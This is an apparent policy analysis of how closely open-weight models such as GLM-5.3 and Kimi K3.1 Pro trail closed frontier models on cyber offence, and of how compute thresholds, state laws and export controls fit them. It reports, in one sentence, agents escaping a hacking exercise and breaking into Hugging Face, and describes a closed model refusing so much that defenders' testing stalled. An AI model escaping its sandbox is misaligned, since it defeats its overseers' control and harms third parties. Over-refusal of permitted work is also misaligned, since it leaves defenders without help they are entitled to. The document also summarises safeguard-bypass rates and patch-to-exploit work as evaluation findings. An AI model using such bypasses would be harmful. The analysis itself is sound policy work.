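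Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index made from cyber tests and found that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. That means January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview, if the lag is counted from GLM-5.3's launch in August, or March or April if it is counted from the paper's publication in October. The estimate agrees well with AISI's four to seven months for GLM-5.2, given how different the two teams' methods were.

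These results suggest that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at building an exploit for a known flaw, but probably not at running a long attack. It got that close on exploits less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, far sooner than the old trend implied.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three networks

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities and planned to publish the weights.

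On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, the first time an open-weight model had reached that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

On this kind of test, an open-weight model had therefore matched Mythos by December 2026. The lag behind Mythos 5 was four to five months when Moonshot launched the model and five to six months when it published the weights. Mythos Preview had come out two months before Mythos 5, so an open-weight model at least as good as Mythos Preview on long attacks took at most about eight months to appear.

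AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July, while the skill available to anyone with the weights had risen a great deal. By December, Anthropic had stronger models than Mythos 5, so K3.1 Pro had matched only the June frontier. The security of a hospital or a water company depends on what attackers can do, so a steady lag does little to protect either.

The effect of Moonshot's reduction is harder to judge. K3.1 Pro may have been even more capable before it, or the reduction may have had little effect on this kind of work. Either way, the model still reached the level that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release.

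### Safeguards that do not come with the weights

ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections that Z.ai added to GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen add that only verified users were to get the most sensitive cyber functions. Of these measures, only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month.

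A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, according to a Times Now article excerpted by ChinaTechNews.com. The precedent may matter more than the two-week delay, which is long enough to test a model but too short to repair the software it can attack.

GLM-5.3's refusal training was weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but government tests of the previous model are consistent with the finding.

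CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its training. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused no offensive cyber tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Attackers don't need to state a malicious purpose, so refusing openly malicious requests gives little protection.

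Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test with it. Such refusals would hinder criminals, but also defenders who have no special access and need to know whether a flaw is serious. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped from a hacking exercise and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

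CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards when they compared capabilities, so that refusals would not lower the scores. Ordinary customers cannot switch them off. For a criminal whom OpenAI and Anthropic would block, the best open-weight model may therefore be the strongest one available, even though it is six months behind. But the safeguards on closed models do not always work. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of phrasings that bypassed those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

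GLM-5.2 was better at protecting its own users. All 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried against it failed, whereas DeepSeek's models had been very vulnerable to hijacking a year earlier.

### Whether defenders used the time

Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws seven months after the announcement. The true share may be higher, since some fixes may be missing from the list, but it would have to be many times higher for the head start to look sufficient.

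Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. In a report listed on its page about open-weight models, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Software companies would have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, which requires changing how they work, not only adding people to look for flaws.

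Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after GLM-5.3's announcement that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Nathan Lambert disagreed about how bad this would be. In an October essay quoted in his *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and little had visibly changed in the month after its release. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected that this would have accelerated attacks but not suddenly changed the kind of danger.

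A surge of critical vulnerabilities, which some people called Black October, came next, followed by a very large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. At the end of the month, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" had perhaps been the wrong word for an expensive and forced change in how companies maintain software. He also pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

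The numbers so far give Lambert some support. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, published by the French site Clubic in November, reported that newly recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI, but the share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%. Because the total doubled, a constant share still means about twice as many exploited flaws, which is consistent with an acceleration.

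It is too early to say that Anthropic was wrong to restrict the model. Lambert infers from the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release that publishing Mythos Preview in April would have been tolerable, but by September defenders had already had access to it for almost five months. Their work may explain the quiet, or attackers may have needed time to adopt a new tool, or the danger may have been exaggerated. The low number of recorded fixes counts against the first explanation, though the partners may have started with the flaws that mattered most.

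### Biology

There is much less evidence about biology, and nobody has published a measurement of the lag as detailed as AISI's for cyber. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how readily the model answers such questions, not how well. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind the best closed models on biological tasks, and the model refused none of those tasks either.

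Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be as capable as it could make it in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, August 2025) reports that this version was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. The trained version was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish the weights.

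OpenAI's 2025 test of an altered gpt-oss is a better way to assess an open-weight model than counting its refusals, which users can remove. It also measures marginal risk directly, by comparing the altered model with what people could already download. But the result depends on how much capability OpenAI managed to draw out of the model. Z.ai more than doubled the exploit score within two months with the same base model, and a later team with better methods might likewise get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

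## Laws that select developers by training compute or revenue

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute to determine which models they cover, and some American states add a test of the developer's revenue. The American compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the European one is 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that none of the leading open-weight models has crossed the American threshold. The Chinese models that came within months of the frontier in 2025 and January 2026 did not reach even the European one.

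Training has become more efficient, so a strong model, whether closed or open-weight, no longer needs 10²⁶ operations. A second problem is that the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, some with little revenue, and changing a threshold does not make those companies easier to regulate.

### Why lawmakers counted operations

A compute threshold can apply before a dangerous model exists, because a developer has to plan the compute for a training run in advance to book the chips. A threshold based on capabilities would have to wait until the model had been trained and tested. Compute is also easy to calculate for anyone with access to the developer's records, by multiplying the chip-hours used by the useful operations a chip performs in an hour.

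A compute threshold exempts most developers from any paperwork because few can afford a training run large enough to exceed it. At DeepSeek V3's efficiency and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $16 million and one of 10²⁶ about $160 million. If lawmakers based the threshold on capability instead, every developer would have to test its models to find out whether the law applied.

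The drawback of a numerical threshold is that it goes out of date. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe this as a general trade-off in regulation in *From Principles to Rules*: specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become obsolete. Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), published about half a year before DeepSeek released V3, because the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast.

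### What the laws require

| Rule | Models or developers covered | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Models above 10²⁵, and others that the European Commission designates | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force |
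| California SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ that cost more than $100 million to train | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same lines as SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
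| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, on California's model | Similar to SB 53, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government how they were training models above a training-compute threshold, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and what safety tests had found. It did not prohibit publishing weights. Schuett and colleagues noted that the order covered only systems more advanced than any that existed at the time.

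The order also covered any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 had about 2% of that speed, or 4% in eight-bit arithmetic. The order also asked for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, but those rules would not have applied to chips that a Chinese company ran in China. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek published R1, which had taken about 4% of the compute that would have triggered a report.

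**The EU AI Act** sets a lower compute threshold and applies it more flexibly. The provider of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, secure the model, and test it, including with simulated attacks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and may argue that the model is an exception.

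Providers that publish a model's weights and certain other information under a free and open-source licence are partly exempt. They do not have to prepare the documentation or the information for other companies, and those outside the EU do not need a representative there. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Llama 3.1-405B is excluded both by Meta's licence, which restricts its use, and by its training compute, which Epoch AI estimates to be well over the compute threshold. Z.ai published GLM-4.7 without restrictions and the model is below the threshold, so EU law requires only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data for it.

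The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission can consider the model's benchmark results, size, data and reach, including whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it. This is probably the most useful provision in the six rules for dealing with a model like GLM-5.3, because it lets a regulator act on evidence about what a model can do.

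The duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models put on the market before the duties began, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to make those models comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai the maximum would be €15 million, about a sixth of its 2025 revenue. The Act covers foreign providers that put a model on the European market, including as a direct download. But the Commission would have to collect the fine from a company in Beijing, and copies already downloaded would remain in use even if the model were withdrawn.

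There is a smaller gap for companies that improve someone else's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, turning V3 into R1 took less than a fifth of the compute used to train V3, so an outside company doing the same work would have stayed below the threshold.

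California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut down the models they controlled, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

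SB 53 requires much less. Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly's summary says that such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for its frontier models.

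Much of SB 53's purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. The report treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions California still has to get right.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's V3, at a reported $5.6 million, would have narrowly exceeded that threshold, but it would have been covered only if someone could prove the distillation. The act's duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so V3 would not have brought DeepSeek under the law.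 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing to amendments that replaced this spending test with California's revenue threshold.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that all three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights.

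### Which models cross the lines

The table shows Epoch AI's compute estimates. Those for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | Open | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Open | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
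| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Open | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
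| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-Max | Closed | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The European compute threshold suited the open-weight models of 2024 because it was above almost everything that small developers could train and below the largest American releases. Then the leading open-weight developers switched to designs that use only a small part of the model for each token, and their training compute fell while their models improved. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 were each roughly four to eight months behind the frontier at release, and each was trained with between a third and three-fifths of the compute that would have triggered the stricter European duties.

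As a result, the compute threshold now sorts open-weight models roughly in reverse order of capability. It covers Llama 3.1-405B, which few people would choose today, but not Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable. The threshold works no better within a single company. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max took about three times as much compute as its open-weight Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which is about as capable.

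The newest models are closer to 10²⁵. Epoch AI's May 2026 data has no compute figure for GLM-5 or Kimi K2.6, but where a developer has published both active parameters and training tokens, compute can be roughly estimated using the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, which gives 6.8 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek reported 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion tokens for V4 Pro, which gives at least 9.4 × 10²⁴. Later stages of training also count towards the European total, so V4 Pro may well have exceeded 10²⁵. Kimi K3 would have exceeded it if Moonshot used about 1.7 times as much compute as for Kimi K2.5, which seems likely for a model that scores nine points higher.

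The European threshold may therefore cover leading open-weight models again, at least for a while. The American threshold is still about ten times V4 Pro's estimated compute.

### The revenue test

Lawmakers added the revenue threshold to spare start-ups the cost of compliance. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the threshold for the main state duties. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, Z.ai will earn about $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. Because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, Z.ai would first count as a large developer in 2029, and only if it had also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

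Revenue is a particularly poor measure for open-weight developers. A company that gives away its main product earns less from it than one that sells access, so a revenue threshold tends to exempt the developers whose models nobody can withdraw after release.

Alibaba and Meta each have revenue far above $500 million, so only the compute threshold keeps their open-weight models outside the state laws. To cover Z.ai, a state would have to change both the revenue and compute thresholds, then enforce the law against a company that may have no staff or assets there.

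The public loses less information when a transparency law misses an open-weight model than when it misses a closed one, because outsiders can test the open-weight model themselves. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's cooperation. However, CAISI can only download a model this way once everyone else can too. The public also does not get the developer's own evidence from before the release or a report of accidents during training.

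### Closed models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on how the company's models had improved. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic then clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training.

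The American threshold would have missed many frontier models even if every developer had kept its weights closed. Efficient training is a problem for compute thresholds in general, and open-weight developers only made the problem visible earlier.

The legal effect on Anthropic is limited. A developer that has trained even one model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold counts as a frontier developer, and Anthropic easily passes the revenue test. In the same forum discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having exceeded that threshold. But SB 53 requires a framework for the company's *frontier models*, and a Claude model trained with less compute is not legally a frontier model, however capable it is, so the public depends on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about it.

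If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind other closed models, as they did in the case Kaplan disclosed, the leading American companies had a smaller compute advantage than the usual comparisons suggest. That would help explain why R1 and Kimi K2.5 arrived so much sooner than the rough lag formula predicts.

backslashN called the news "really bad" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov thought this depended on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods found since then have made training about three times more efficient. Matching Fable 5 would then still take 10²⁶, so the American line would just about catch a copy made today. The same gain in efficiency next year would put a copy well below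 it.

### The threshold as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly reply that they never meant compute to be the only test. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommended using compute as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and leaving decisions about safety measures to later evaluations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose approach SB 53 follows, similarly advised combining compute with other measures. The EU's approach is similar, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

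Thresholds also still cover the companies with the most compute, which have so far been the first to develop new dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had Mythos Preview months before any open-weight model could do similar work. If a law makes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report what they find, governments can learn about a capability before it spreads, even if the law never applies to companies that catch up later, such as Z.ai.

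Governments can lower the lines as well. The Commission can change the European one without a new act, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions. The difficulty is how far the lines would have to fall. To keep covering models of the same capability, a threshold has to shrink as fast as training becomes more efficient. Over the three years from October 2023, a line of 10²⁶ would have had to fall to:

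- 6 × 10²⁴ if training becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year, the rate measured for image recognition;
- 3 × 10²⁴ at Aschenbrenner's rate of about 3.2 times;
- 5 × 10²³ at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models.

The highest of these thresholds would not cover Kimi K2.5, while the lowest would cover models trained with less than twice GPT-3's compute, an amount that a very large number of companies can now afford. A low threshold also covers old, weak models. Any threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek V3 also covers Llama 3-70B, which is much weaker even though it took more than twice as much compute to train.

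In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

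Sacks repeated his objection at the end of November. Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that this ratio was too high for most Claude models, which were less than ten times above the proposed line, if they were above it at all. Sacks's objection is stronger for future models, because a run of 10²⁵ operations keeps getting cheaper and more start-ups will cross that line every year. Yet the line he considers too low would have missed every Chinese open-weight model in the table. No single compute threshold would both exempt American start-ups and cover Moonshot and Z.ai.

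### Selecting by capability, company or host

The main alternative is to test what models can do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026 that take this approach. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic's draft also contained a harm test, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

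A capability test works on efficiently trained models, because a model that can build exploits fails it whether training took 10²⁴ operations or 10²⁷. It works less well on foreign open-weight developers. An American regulator can test GLM-5.3 after Z.ai publishes it, and could then stop American companies from offering it. But the regulator cannot make Z.ai submit the model before release unless Z.ai wants something in return, such as access to American customers. Regulators also need a threshold for deciding which models to test, and may keep using training compute for that.

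Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using *pretraining loss* instead, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Laboratories would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures the model rather than the effort that went into it, so it accounts for better training methods. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out everything a model learns during reinforcement learning. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so a limit on pretraining loss would have treated them the same, although GLM-5.3 is far better at building exploits. The proposal is also voluntary, so it depends on Chinese developers joining.

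Another approach is to regulate whole companies, which makes sense if the danger comes partly from what a developer does internally, such as using AI to build its next model. A rule tied to one released model may not cover that work. In January 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a state commission for "frontier AI companies", defined as organisations above a certain scale that do substantial AI research and development in California. The commission would cover all of Anthropic's work, including a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, but not a developer whose researchers work in Beijing or Hangzhou.

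California's government went further in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations that the state write baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Applying standards to every company would avoid the need to choose a threshold, but it would burden the small developers that thresholds were meant to spare. A shutdown order would not reach downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. SB 1047's shutdown provision covered only models under the developer's control for the same reason.

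The companies that host open-weight models for customers are easier to reach. Many are American, and they run Chinese models for large numbers of businesses. They could apply the same server-side protections as the developer of a closed model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes security duties for hosts as well as for developers and users. Rules for hosts would work whatever a model cost to train and wherever its developer was based. They would cover ordinary customers far better than determined attackers, who can rent processors and run GLM-5.3 themselves. A government could reach those attackers only by extending the duties to companies that rent out processors, and even then the duties would not cover people who own their hardware.

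## Licences, export controls and pauses applied to closed models

Laws that select developers by compute or revenue mostly require plans, tests and reports. Export controls, licences and pauses are stronger because they can keep a finished model from its users or stop a company from training the next one. The US government tried an export control on weights in 2025 and a review of new models in 2026, and exempted open-weight models from both. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind.

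With open-weight models about six months behind, withholding a closed model keeps its capabilities from criminals for about that long, unless it also slows open-weight developers. Licences, export controls and pauses are more useful against accidents inside the companies that train the most capable models, a risk that the lag does little to change.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government first set out to control model weights in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office.

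The rule would have required a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS would normally have refused, except for 18 close partners such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in the United States or those 18 places could also have kept weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security standards. The rule also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to US export controls. It put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or API.

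BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to rebuild. The design and code are often public, but producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. A single theft could also be enough to spread the weights, since anyone with the file can copy it, and a terrorist group that obtained it might keep the model's full capabilities permanently. BIS left out models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored them worldwide and foreign developers offered similar ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no existing model had reached the threshold, so the rule was meant for the next generation.

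BIS exempted open-weight models because it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It attributed this gap in part to closed developers having more compute and keeping their better algorithms secret. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could study safety, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and governments could test the models themselves.

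The exemption would have let an American company publish a controlled model's weights worldwide without a licence, even though it would have needed one to send the same weights to a company in Brazil. BIS would presumably have refused that licence.

BIS's first reason soon looked weaker because DeepSeek published R1 five days after the rule appeared. On some tests, R1 was only about four months behind the first closed reasoning model.

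### Why the control would have shrunk

BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. It reasoned that nobody who wanted to misuse AI would steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, calls this a ratchet, because every improvement in open models exempts more closed models.

Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released in July 2025, shows how quickly this could happen. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that its training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold. On Epoch AI's index, no closed model scored higher than Kimi K2.5 until GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4. Under this exemption, the control on a closed model lasts exactly as long as the open-weight lag. Grok 4 would therefore have lost its controlled status when Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, between six and seven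 months after Grok 4's release.

That is how BIS explained the exemption in the introduction to the rule. The binding text works differently, because it converts capability into compute. A closed model trained with *C* operations is exempt if

*C* < max(10²⁶, *N*)

where *N* is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. BIS added that *N* should not fall as algorithms improve, so the threshold could only rise.

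Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If Moonshot's methods count as published, *N* for a model of that capability is at most this number, which is a seventeenth of 10²⁶. Even Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would not have moved the threshold. Under the binding text, Grok 4 would therefore have remained subject to control even though anyone could download a model at least as good.

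The binding exemption suited a follower like Meta, which caught up by using more compute, but not DeepSeek and Moonshot, which caught up with much less. The rule would have either covered fewer and fewer closed models or kept protecting weights that were no longer worth stealing, depending on which version officials applied.

The BIS rule also covered distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single closed model, the compute used to train that closed model counted towards the new model's total. For example, if a closed model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and another developer used its answers for a fifth of a training run of 5 × 10²⁴, the new model would count as having taken more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and exporting its weights would require a licence. The control would no longer apply if the developer published the weights, and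 US officials worry most about distillation by Chinese developers who do publish theirs.

A company could also improve an open-weight model and keep the result private without making it subject to the controls. The binding text allowed up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations of additional training, or more in some cases. The 2.5 × 10²⁵ figure is over four times the compute used for all of Kimi K2.5's training.

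The rule might have increased demand for the open models it exempted. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that countries outside the favoured group could turn to open-source models to get around its restrictions.

None of this happened, because the government withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives the reasons as the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier. It doesn't mention open-weight models. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that officials were told not to enforce the rule while the department prepared a formal notice and a replacement.

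Open-weight models therefore did not defeat the Diffusion Rule. BIS had also defended it as a way to spread advanced AI in stages, so that governments could understand each generation and prepare safeguards before the weights spread. A six-month lag shortens the time for that but does not eliminate it.

### The review of new models in 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived the idea of government control. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order set up classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period for the government to review a model before release (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

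The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model. Selected partners then get early access to protect critical infrastructure, much as in Project Glasswing. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without a statute. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* includes the objection that the order was still creating a system that could be used for licensing, and that most laboratory staff could not know how the system worked because they lacked security clearances.

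Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the public lost access altogether. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the department apparently acted because Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards. The article objects that the department relied on neither formal tests nor an agreed definition of a model too dangerous to release.

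On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that did not cooperate. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* came to a similar conclusion in October. The description seems fair, since needing the government's approval to launch a product is very close to needing a licence, whatever the order calls it. The Center accepts that the action against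 Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

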